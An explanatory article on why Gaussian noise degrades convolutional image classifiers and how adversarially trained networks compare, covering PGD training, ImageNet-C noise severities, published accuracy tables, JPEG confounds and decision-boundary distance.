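# Why Gaussian noise harms standard convolutional networks, and how adversarially trained networks differ

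## Gaussian noise, convolutional networks and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Since 2012 many of the best-known classifiers have been convolutional neural networks, which have persistently struggled with Gaussian noise. This noise adds a random number to every pixel and makes the picture grainy. A person still sees the toucan, but the network often names something else. Networks trained on adversarial examples (images slightly altered to cause errors) often handle the noise much better, although their training includes no Gaussian noise. In some published comparisons, however, they do worse than standard networks. Researchers made most of the central measurements between 2018 and 2022.

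### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A color image is stored as a block of numbers, with one value for red, green and blue at every pixel, here scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) examines a version of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made the design popular, with 64 filters in its first layer. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colors, so it has 363 weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 363 pixel values by the weight at the same position, and adds the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network repeats this at positions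 across the image, and the resulting grid of sums is the filter's activation map.

Sixty-four filters give 64 activation maps. The next layer takes these maps as its input channels, just as the first layer took red, green and blue, and applies its own filters. Between layers, the network passes every value through a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear operation.

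The maps also shrink from layer to layer, which is called downsampling. A filter can move several pixels at a time, or a pooling layer can keep only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a small network for handwritten digits. It has a layer of 32 filters and a layer of 64, each followed by 2 × 2 pooling, and then a layer of 1,024 units, each connected to every value from the preceding layer. Each pooling halves the height and width of the maps, so a unit late in the network depends on a much larger part of the image than one filter covers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which also recur in this literature, use the same kinds of layers but many more of them.

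Training sets the network's weights using labeled images. The weights start out random, and the training program measures a loss on the images, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The program then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

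### Noise, clipping and severity

Additive Gaussian noise replaces an image x by x + δ, where every entry of δ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the draws lie between −σ and σ. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so the program clips any sum outside this range to the nearer limit, and the noise that reaches the network is no longer strictly Gaussian. The effect of clipping depends on σ and on the image. At a mid-gray pixel of 0.5, noise with σ = 0.08 practically never reaches a limit, while noise with σ = 0.38 goes past one in nearly a fifth of the draws. At a fully black pixel, clipping returns the value to 0 in half of the draws whatever σ is, so the noise can only brighten the pixel.

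Most studies take their noise from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two test sets released with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts. Each kind comes in five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The benchmark's rules allow ordinary crops and flips in training but discourage training on the test corruptions.

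Two other corruptions in the noise group are easy to confuse with Gaussian noise. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons, so its size depends on the pixel's brightness. Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and replaces the rest with 0 or 1. Bit errors can have this effect.

For Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, the five values of σ are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not list them in their paper, which refers to its released code instead. An adapted copy of that code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains exactly these values for ImageNet-sized images and a milder series, from 0.04 to 0.10, for 32 × 32 images. Independent evidence comes from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), which compared the benchmark's noisy images with images given noise of known strength and found that they matched at the same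 five values. Chen and colleagues write severity 1 as N(0, 0.08), where 0.08 is the standard deviation, although the second number in this notation is conventionally the variance. Reading it as a variance would give σ = 0.28, which is stronger than severity 4.

On the usual 0-to-255 scale of image files, σ = 0.08 is about 20 gray levels and σ = 0.38 is about 97. At the highest severity, it is no longer safe to assume that people can recognize the object. *SwordBench* (2026), an evaluation that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. In its tests, Gaussian noise noticeably hurt the performance of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, from severity 3 onward.

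Papers often report ImageNet-C results as a "corruption error", which is a network's error summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, times 100. For Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80 and AlexNet an average error of 88.6%. ResNet-50 therefore misclassifies about 71% of the noisy images, compared with 23.9% of the clean ones. A small part of this increase may come from compression rather than noise, since the benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files.

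### Two training objectives

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish two meanings of robustness. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy on images whose corruptions, natural or randomly generated, are chosen without regard to the network. Adversarial robustness is the worst-case accuracy, measured when someone searches for the small change most harmful to that particular network. The same difference applies to training. Let θ be all the weights, x an image, y its label, L the loss and E the average over the training data. Let S be the set of changes that the adversary (in practice an algorithm) may make.

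| Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|
| minimize over θ: E [ L(θ, x, y) ] | minimize over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |

The right-hand column is the min-max objective in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. For every image, the inner maximization looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image, still with the original label. If the loss stays small even at the worst δ, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. (Replacing the maximum by an average over random δ gives Gaussian augmentation, training on noisy images.)

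Researchers usually define S by a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a radius ε that the norm must not exceed. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets the adversary change every value in the image by up to 8 gray levels. An L2 radius limits the combined size of the changes, so the adversary can concentrate them in a few pixels or spread them across the image. With ε = 3, which Chen and colleagues used on ImageNet, the adversary can turn three black pixels white if it changes nothing else, because nine values each change from 0 to 1 and √9 = 3. If it instead changes every value in a 224 × 224 image equally, each can change by less than 0.008, or about two gray levels.

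### One step of projected gradient descent

No formula gives the worst δ for a deep network, so an algorithm has to search for it. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is a little confusing, because the search climbs the loss; it descends on the loss with its sign reversed. It begins at the original image or at a random point within the allowed radius, and then repeats one update:

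1. Run the network on x + δ and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient g of that loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. This gives one number per pixel value, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change there.
3. Move δ uphill by a fixed step size α. Under an L2 limit the update adds α · g / ‖g‖₂, a step of length α in the direction of the gradient. Under an L∞ limit it adds α · sign(g), which moves every value by the full α, up or down.
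4. Project: if δ has left the allowed set, bring it back to the nearest point inside, and keep x + δ between 0 and 1.

If the L2 limit is 3 and a step takes δ to length 3.2, the projection multiplies every entry by 3/3.2, which shortens δ without changing its direction. Under an L∞ limit of 8 gray levels, if a step moves an entry from +7 to +9, the projection sets it back to +8 without changing the other entries.

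Chen and colleagues ran seven such steps of length 0.5. Starting from the clean image, these cover a distance of at most 3.5, just enough to reach the edge of the allowed ball. Mądry and colleagues also took seven steps on CIFAR-10, each of 2 gray levels, with a limit of 8. After the search, the training program updates the weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary one. Training takes longer because each update requires seven extra forward and backward passes through the network. For small radii, a single large step often works nearly as well, and Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) mostly used this shortcut in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*.

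PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. To test how close it gets, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different points with very similar losses, and none found an outlier with a much higher loss. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the highest loss any gradient-based search could find, though it cannot exclude rare, isolated points of higher loss.

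Adversarial training at least partly protects networks against adversarial attacks. When Chen and colleagues attacked their two versions of ResNet-50 with the settings used in training, the standard network classified 0.35% of the images correctly and the adversarially trained one 36.11%. The adversarially trained network was somewhat less accurate on clean images.

### How long is the noise?

The radius ε measures the length of the adversary's change, and we can measure Gaussian noise the same way. If an image has n values, the squared length of the noise is a sum of n squared draws, each of which averages σ². The sum is close to nσ², so the length is close to σ√n. For large n it is very close, because the length varies between noise samples with a standard deviation of only about σ/√2, however many values the image has. Kireev and colleagues describe the noise geometrically as lying almost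 entirely on a sphere of radius σ√n around the clean image.

TensorFlow's dataset catalog lists ImageNet-C images as 224 × 224 × 3 arrays, which have 150,528 values, with a square root of about 388. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55. Multiplying each square root by the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise gives the noise's approximate length before clipping.

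| Severity | σ, ImageNet-C | Length σ√n | σ, CIFAR-10-C | Length σ√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31.0 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 46.6 | 0.06 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 69.8 | 0.08 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 100.9 | 0.09 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147.4 | 0.10 | 5.5 |

Clipping pixel values reduces the length of the noise vector, especially at high severities. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports a measured average length of 99.3 for ImageNet-C at severity 5, about a third below the calculated 147. JPEG compression, which smooths fine grain, may account for some of the difference. At severity 1, far fewer pixel values come near a limit, so 31 is a fair estimate.

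The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (severity 1, σ = 0.08) has a length of about 31, roughly ten times that of the largest change, of length 3, in the adversarial training of Chen and colleagues. The noise length typically varies by only a few hundredths, so in practice a random draw will never be as short as 3. Noise of that length would need a σ of about 0.008, a tenth of the severity 1 value.

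The mismatch occurs on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 radius of 0.1 and found that accuracy rose on corruptions more than ten times that length. They also point out that robustness to adversarial changes does not extend far beyond the training radius. The min-max objective puts no constraint on the loss outside the ball, so the objective alone is not enough to explain why training against a change of length 3 affects how a network behaves under one of length 31.

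## How large the accuracy gap is, and when it reverses

On ImageNet, adversarial training with an L2 radius of 3 can make a network much more accurate under noise with an L2 norm ten times as large, but it can also make the network less accurate. Chen and colleagues found both results when they compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The clean accuracies below cover all 50,000 validation images, while the noise accuracies cover only the images that both versions of a network classify correctly without noise.

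| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, standard | 56.52% | 69.78% | 76.13% |
| Clean images, adversarially trained | 39.83% | 43.57% | 57.90% |
| Gaussian noise, standard | 10.79% | 56.36% | 45.72% |
| Gaussian noise, adversarially trained | 55.95% | 26.56% | 33.57% |
| Difference under noise, in points | +45.2 | −29.8 | −12.2 |

Under Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained AlexNet is about five times as accurate as the standard one. The gap reverses for the other two architectures. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet is 30 points less accurate than the standard one, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 12 points less accurate.

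The first two architectures show much the same pattern on shot and impulse noise. Adversarial training raises AlexNet's accuracy from 10.93% to 53.12% on shot noise and from 8.66% to 52.15% on impulse noise, but lowers GoogLeNet's by 26 and 18 points. The results for ResNet-50 are mixed, with the adversarially trained version doing slightly better on shot noise (43.61% against 41.42%) and slightly worse on impulse noise (41.18% against 45.45%). Chen and colleagues also tested speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels, and found that even AlexNet gains only 10 points, from 15.46% to 25.71%.

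### Which images the comparison leaves out

The test uses only images that both networks classify correctly without noise, so every error comes from the noise. Otherwise, a network with low clean accuracy would look fragile because of mistakes it already made on clean images. The shared sets contain 17,693 images for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50.

Restricting the comparison to images that both networks classify correctly when clean favors the adversarially trained network, though. Going by the clean accuracies, the standard ResNet-50 classifies about 38,070 clean images correctly and the adversarially trained one 28,950. The shared set therefore excludes about 10,700 images that only the standard network gets right, but about 1,600 that only the adversarially trained one does. For GoogLeNet the two numbers are roughly 14,700 and 1,500. Adversarial training would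 probably look worse than it does in the table if the comparison counted all noisy images classified correctly.

Each pair has its own set of images, so the table also cannot be used to rank the architectures. The 55.95% for the adversarially trained AlexNet comes from a smaller and presumably easier set than the 33.57% for ResNet-50.

### Two doubtful figures and a confound

The ResNet-50 reversal may be largely a misprint. Chen and colleagues print an average of 48.80% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 over the 15 corruptions, but the 15 values they print average 48.07%. For the other five networks, the printed and recomputed averages agree to within a tenth of a point. If the printed average is correct, the individual values are too low by 11 points in total, and the Gaussian value is the most likely error. The other two adversarially trained networks score two or three points higher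 on Gaussian noise than on shot noise, whereas this one scores ten points lower. Adding the missing 11 points to its Gaussian value would give 44.6%, about one point above its shot-noise accuracy and one point below the standard network. This does not prove which number is wrong, but the 12-point loss is too doubtful to support strong conclusions.

The 10.79% for the standard AlexNet is also odd. Hendrycks and Dietterich's average error of 88.6% means that AlexNet classifies 11.4% of all noisy images correctly. It ought to do clearly better on the shared images, which exclude everything it gets wrong when clean. ResNet-50 does, with about 29% on all images and 45.72% on the shared ones, but AlexNet's shared figure is slightly lower. If both AlexNet figures described the same noise and weights, it would do a little better on images outside the shared set than on those in it, although it misclassifies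 two thirds of the outside images even without noise. That is hard to believe, so the two tests probably differed, perhaps in the noise or in the preparation of the images.

The standard AlexNet's 11.4% accuracy on 50,000 images means it classified 5,700 correctly. Even if all 5,700 were in the shared set, it would score 32% there, 24 points below its adversarially trained counterpart. Adversarial training therefore still improves AlexNet's accuracy, although the true gap may be well under 45 points.

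The two networks in each pair may also differ in more than adversarial training, because Chen and colleagues downloaded the standard networks from the collection that comes with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and trained the adversarial ones themselves. They used the same settings for all three architectures: 90 passes through the data, a starting learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. GoogLeNet is the most worrying case, because adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images by 26 points, against 17 for AlexNet and 18 for ResNet-50, and left it barely more accurate than the adversarially trained AlexNet. Settings that suit ResNet-50 may have suited GoogLeNet badly, and some of GoogLeNet's 30-point loss under noise may therefore reflect a poor training run. Training a standard GoogLeNet with the same code and settings would have shown whether this was so.

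### Other adversarially trained networks on ImageNet

A second set of measurements avoids the shared-image restriction. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested adversarially trained networks from other research groups on every image in ImageNet-C. A supplement, *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, gives the accuracies for single corruptions. The networks included two ResNets trained against L∞ adversaries, the deeper of which, ResNet-152, also had an extra denoising layer. They also included an AlexNet trained with universal adversarial training, in which the adversary searches for a single change that harms the network on many images.

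| Network | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 29.3% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 19.1% | 12.4% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 35.7% | 34.3% | 29.6% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 35.2% | 34.4% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet, standard | 11.4% | 10.6% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial training | 20.1% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 22.2% |

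AlexNet again gains accuracy and ResNet-50 again loses it, even though the weights, adversaries and selection of images are different. This is the best evidence that the reversal across architectures is more than an accident of one laboratory's training runs. AlexNet's gain is much smaller here, at 9 points, but this test also includes the many images that AlexNet gets wrong without noise.

Under Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 9 points below the standard one, partly because its clean accuracy is lower. Rusak and colleagues report clean accuracies of 75.2% for the standard network and 60.5% for the adversarially trained one. The standard network keeps 39% of its clean accuracy under noise and the adversarially trained one keeps 34%, so the adversarially trained network is still modestly more fragile.

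Adversarial training leaves ResNet-152's accuracy on Gaussian noise practically unchanged compared with standard training, but it lowers average accuracy over all corruptions by 10 points. The largest losses are on fog and contrast.

Chen and colleagues' three pairs fall in the order we would expect if adversarial training helps networks that handle noise badly and harms those that already handle it well. But a network with a very low score has little to lose and much to gain, so some such pattern would appear by chance alone. ResNet-152 also doesn't fit the pattern, because the standard version handles noise better than the standard ResNet-50, yet adversarial training barely lowers its accuracy under noise.

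### CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits

On small images the result is more favorable. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) also compared standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Both papers used a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters in each layer, as the standard network. Their tables report three kinds of noise related to Gaussian noise but leave out Gaussian noise itself, on which the researchers had trained another network.

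| CIFAR-10-C | Standard, Ford and colleagues | Standard, Yin and colleagues | Adversarially trained, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 54.3% | 68.8% |

The adversarially trained network is more accurate than the standard one on every kind of noise. In Yin and colleagues' figures, it scores 83% on shot noise, against 68% for the standard network, and 69% on impulse noise, against 54%. Its accuracy on clean images is lower, at 87% against 96%. Shot noise therefore lowers the standard network's accuracy by 29 points and the adversarially trained network's by less than 5.

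The two papers confirm each other less strongly than they seem to, because they almost certainly tested the same adversarially trained network. Their figures for it agree to a tenth of a point on all three types of noise. Their standard networks differ by 8 points on shot noise, so adversarial training improves accuracy by 15 or 23 points, depending on which is the baseline. Two standard networks of the same design can evidently differ under noise by half as much as the effect being measured, and most of the ImageNet comparisons also rely on one network of each kind.

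For Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues instead estimated, for each test image, the σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Adversarial training raised this σ on average, so its benefit on CIFAR-10 extends to Gaussian noise, at least at levels that cause only rare errors.

Adversarial training may work better against noise on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet because the noise is smaller relative to the training radius. An L∞ radius of 8/255 allows a change of L2 length up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has lengths from 2.2 to 5.5. The noise is therefore at most about three times as long as the largest change allowed in training, compared with at least ten times in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test. The comparison is rough because the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were trained with different norms. It also doesn't explain why AlexNet gained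 accuracy when GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with the same noise and training radius, did not.

Adversarial training does not always improve accuracy on small images either. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The standard network classified 96.9% of the noisy digits correctly and the adversarially trained one 78.2%, although their accuracies on clean digits were less than a point apart. With pepper noise, the standard network scored 81.4% and the adversarially trained one 27.5%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network having learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Changes too small to cross the threshold then have no effect, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and when it pushes a pixel across the threshold, the network treats black as white or white as black.

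This trick works against the small per-pixel changes of an L∞ adversary. Rusak and colleagues report in their appendix that a standard network scored 96% on impulse noise in a corrupted version of MNIST, while the L∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 55%. A network trained against an L2 adversary scored 97%, one point above its own standard counterpart. The MNIST reversal therefore seems to come from a shortcut available under one choice of norm, and it is weak evidence about photographs.

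In 2020, Rusak and colleagues noted that published results conflicted on whether adversarial training helps against corruptions. They contrasted their ImageNet results with the gains on CIFAR-10-C and with an earlier report by Hendrycks and Dietterich that a variant called adversarial logit pairing improved accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet-C. That report is a poor counterexample, because later work found that the variant does not make networks robust to adversaries.

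### How JPEG compression distorts the measurement

Accuracy on noisy ImageNet images also depends on whether the experimenter adds the noise in memory or uses the compressed JPEG files released as ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues tried both with an Inception v3 network that they had trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At severity 5, it classified 57% of the images correctly when the noise was added in memory and 10% when the images came from the JPEG files. They show one noisy photograph that the network labels "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

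The trap matters most when someone compares two kinds of training. Averaged over all five severities, Ford and colleagues' Gaussian-noise accuracies were as follows.

| Inception v3 | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise raises accuracy by 27 points when the noisy images stay in memory, but by less than 4 when they are saved as JPEG files. Compression barely affects the standard network, but it removes nearly all of the noise-trained network's advantage. A likely reason is that JPEG processes neighboring pixels together in blocks, which links the noise in one pixel to the noise in those around it. The network was trained on noise that is independent in each pixel, which is slightly different.

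A network can do well on compressed images and still fail this way. On JPEG compression alone, which is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, the noise-trained network scored 63.6% and the standard one 56.2%. The noise-trained network failed when noise and compression were combined.

Noise training does not always cause this collapse. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an Inception v3 that already worked well on clean images, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. Its score on the JPEG files rose from 42.0% to 60.8%. The fall from 57% to 10% therefore reflects the fragility of one network's training more than the effects of noise training in general.

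Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the JPEG files throughout, as the benchmark's creators advise for reproducibility. Their figures are a fair comparison on those files, but they don't show how the same networks would perform under pure Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues could not fill this gap because they knew of no public ImageNet network at the time that adversarial training had made substantially robust.

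The same caution applies when comparing figures from different papers. Yin and colleagues added noise in memory and measured 44.9% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files and measured 29.3% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy. Some of the 16-point difference may come from training, because the two groups used different copies of the network. CIFAR-10-C does not have the JPEG problem because its creators released it as uncompressed arrays.

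### Is noise especially harmful?

Gaussian noise is known as a particular weakness of convolutional networks largely because of results from AlexNet. Ranking the corruptions by accuracy shows how far other standard networks share this weakness.

| Standard network | Source | Three most harmful corruptions, worst first | Rank of Gaussian noise among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Chen and colleagues | impulse noise, Gaussian noise, shot noise | 2nd |
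| GoogLeNet | Chen and colleagues | glass blur, defocus blur, impulse noise | 9th |
| ResNet-50 | Chen and colleagues | glass blur, shot noise, frost | 5th |
| ResNet-50 | Rusak and colleagues | impulse noise, glass blur, shot noise | 4th |
| ResNet-152 | Rusak and colleagues | impulse noise, glass blur, shot noise | 4th |

Noise is especially harmful to AlexNet, whose three worst corruptions are the three noises. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 in the same study, the worst corruption is glass blur, which shifts pixels locally, as frosted glass does. It reduces GoogLeNet's accuracy to 22.41% and ResNet-50's to 24.92%, far below their accuracy on any noise. Gaussian noise ranks near the middle of the corruptions for GoogLeNet. For the two ResNets tested on all images, noise and glass blur are both among the most harmful corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues' standard network does worst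 on impulse noise (54% accuracy), followed closely by glass blur (57%).

These ranks depend on the severities that the benchmark's creators chose. With a milder series of σ values, Gaussian noise would rank lower for the same networks. Measuring how much noise it takes to cause an error avoids this problem. Rusak and colleagues drew a random noise pattern for each image and increased its strength until the standard ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer. The median length (L2 norm) of the noise at that point was 39.0. On ImageNet this corresponds to a σ of about 0.10, between severities 1 and 2, where a person can still easily recognize most objects.

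CIFAR-10 networks fail at lower noise levels. In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) found that a standard ResNet-18 withstood noise up to a σ of about 8 gray levels, or 0.03, and then lost accuracy sharply. The mildest noise in CIFAR-10-C, at about 10 gray levels, is beyond that point. They also tested a modified ResNet-18 in which a randomly chosen 90% of the outputs in the early layers are fixed at zero. Trained only on clean images, this network remained accurate up to a σ of about 16. A change in architecture can therefore double the tolerable noise without adversarial training. This makes it less surprising that AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 respond so differently to the same adversarial training.

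### How people compare

By 2017, networks had caught up with people on clean photographs. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance Under Visual Distortions*, cite ImageNet error rates of 5.1% for people and 3.57% for a leading network, counting an answer as correct if the right class is among the top five guesses. They then asked people and networks to classify images with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise or blur, and people were more accurate under both. At high levels of distortion, the errors of people and networks showed little correlation.

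*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) shows how much of this disadvantage comes from training. People and networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, and people averaged 99.3% on the validation part of their test. On distorted images, people did far better than networks trained only on clean images. Networks fine-tuned on the distorted images came close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, but people were still more accurate at the strongest ones. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), which used small images, recent networks beat people on the clean test set, but two of them lost considerable accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05.

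Rusak and colleagues conclude from Dodge and Karam's study and from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, that accuracy falls much faster for networks than for people as the distortion grows. These studies don't provide a human score comparable to those in the ImageNet-C tables. The tasks differed, and choosing among 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, is hard for an untrained person even without noise. But the human results show that noisy images often still contain enough information to identify the object, so lost information doesn't fully explain the standard networks' errors.

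### Newer networks

Standard networks have become more accurate under noise without adversarial training. On the JPEG files, AlexNet, from 2012, correctly classifies 11.4% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 29.3% for ResNet-50, 35.7% for ResNet-152 and 42.0% for Rusak and colleagues' standard Inception v3. The 17.9-point gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 is twice AlexNet's gain from universal adversarial training on the same files.

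These measurements date from 2019 and 2020 and cover even older designs, so they should not be used to rank the models in use in 2026. Newer pretrained models can still be vulnerable to noise. In the SwordBench tests, it already harmed CLIP at severity 3, where the noise length is about 70. The standard ResNet-50 fails at a median length of 39. However, CLIP learned from far more data, and the SwordBench result does not compare standard with adversarial training, so it does not show whether adversarial training would help or harm a model like CLIP.

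## Distance to the decision boundary: what links random noise to adversarial examples

Noise and adversarial perturbations both cause errors by moving an image across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the network's predicted class changes. If adversarial training pushes that surface away from an image, it should protect the image against both. This relationship is exact for a linear classifier, where a formula converts the error rate under noise into the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Deep networks follow the formula surprisingly well at low error rates. At the noise levels of ImageNet-C, however, the formula fails for at least one adversarially trained network and probably for two.

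### The linear case

For an image that the classifier labels correctly, let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. The rival scores higher when m is below zero. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. In a linear classifier, g is the same at every input, so adding noise δ changes m by exactly g · δ, the sum of each noise value times the matching entry of g.

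The noise values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, so their weighted sum is normal too. Its mean is zero and its variance is the sum of σ²gᵢ² over all entries, which gives a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. An error occurs when this sum falls below −m. The error rate μ is therefore

μ = Φ(−m / (σ‖g‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw lies below t.

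An adversary would move the image straight against the gradient, because each unit of length in that direction lowers the margin by ‖g‖, the most that any direction can achieve. The nearest error therefore lies at distance d = m/‖g‖. Substituting d into the first formula gives μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, is negative for error rates below one half.

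Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, so an adversarial perturbation can be less than a twentieth as long as the noise. With only three pixel values instead of 3,072, the noise would be about 0.17 long, but the nearest error would still be at 0.23, because the formula for that distance does not include the number of pixels.

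The error rate falls very fast as the distance d to the boundary grows. It is 16% when d equals σ, 0.1% at 3.1σ and one in a million at 4.8σ. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with noise of σ = 0.6, a linear classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ for its nearest error to be more than 5 away. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of length 5 is almost invisible.

### Why the gradient matters as much as the margin

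Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger and the network's confidence much higher, but the gradient also grows tenfold and the boundary stays where it was. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to how much noise would change the network's prediction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) confirmed this on trained networks in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. The usual confidence score estimated the error rate under noise badly, while estimates based on m/(σ‖g‖) were much more accurate.

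Han and colleagues also extended the formula to many classes. Each rival class has its own boundary, with its own margin and gradient. Adding up the error rates for each boundary would count a noisy image twice if it crossed two of them. They avoided this by using a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. In the networks they examined, the boundaries were far from perpendicular, so the correlations mattered.

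For a deep network, m and g at the clean image describe the boundary only as far as the network behaves linearly. Han and colleagues tested the estimate on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, comparing it with the error rate over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The estimate was good for small σ but worsened as σ grew. Averaging the margin and its gradient over several noisy copies improved it, which suggests that the slope at the clean image differs from the slope at noisy images.

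### Why a random direction is so weak

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in n dimensions has length about σ√n, but only its component along the gradient, typically of size σ, changes the margin of a linear classifier. On a 224 × 224 color image, that component is about 1/388 of the length, so almost all of the noise moves the image parallel to the decision boundary. An adversary can direct a perturbation of the same length entirely along the gradient, which changes the margin about 388 times as much.

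*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, for linear classifiers with n input dimensions, random noise must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the classification. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this rule to deep networks whose decision boundaries are flat enough. They also considered an adversary who can use only k randomly chosen dimensions, which ranges from a random direction when k = 1 to the ordinary adversary when k = n. This adversary needs a change of length about √(n/k) times d, where d is the length the ordinary adversary needs. Losing 99% of the dimensions therefore makes the required change only ten times as long, which may still be hard to see.

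Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four standard networks, using 1,000 images for each: a small LeNet trained on MNIST, another trained on CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. They divided the length each restricted adversary needed by the length the rule predicts. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the adversary could use only 1% of the dimensions.

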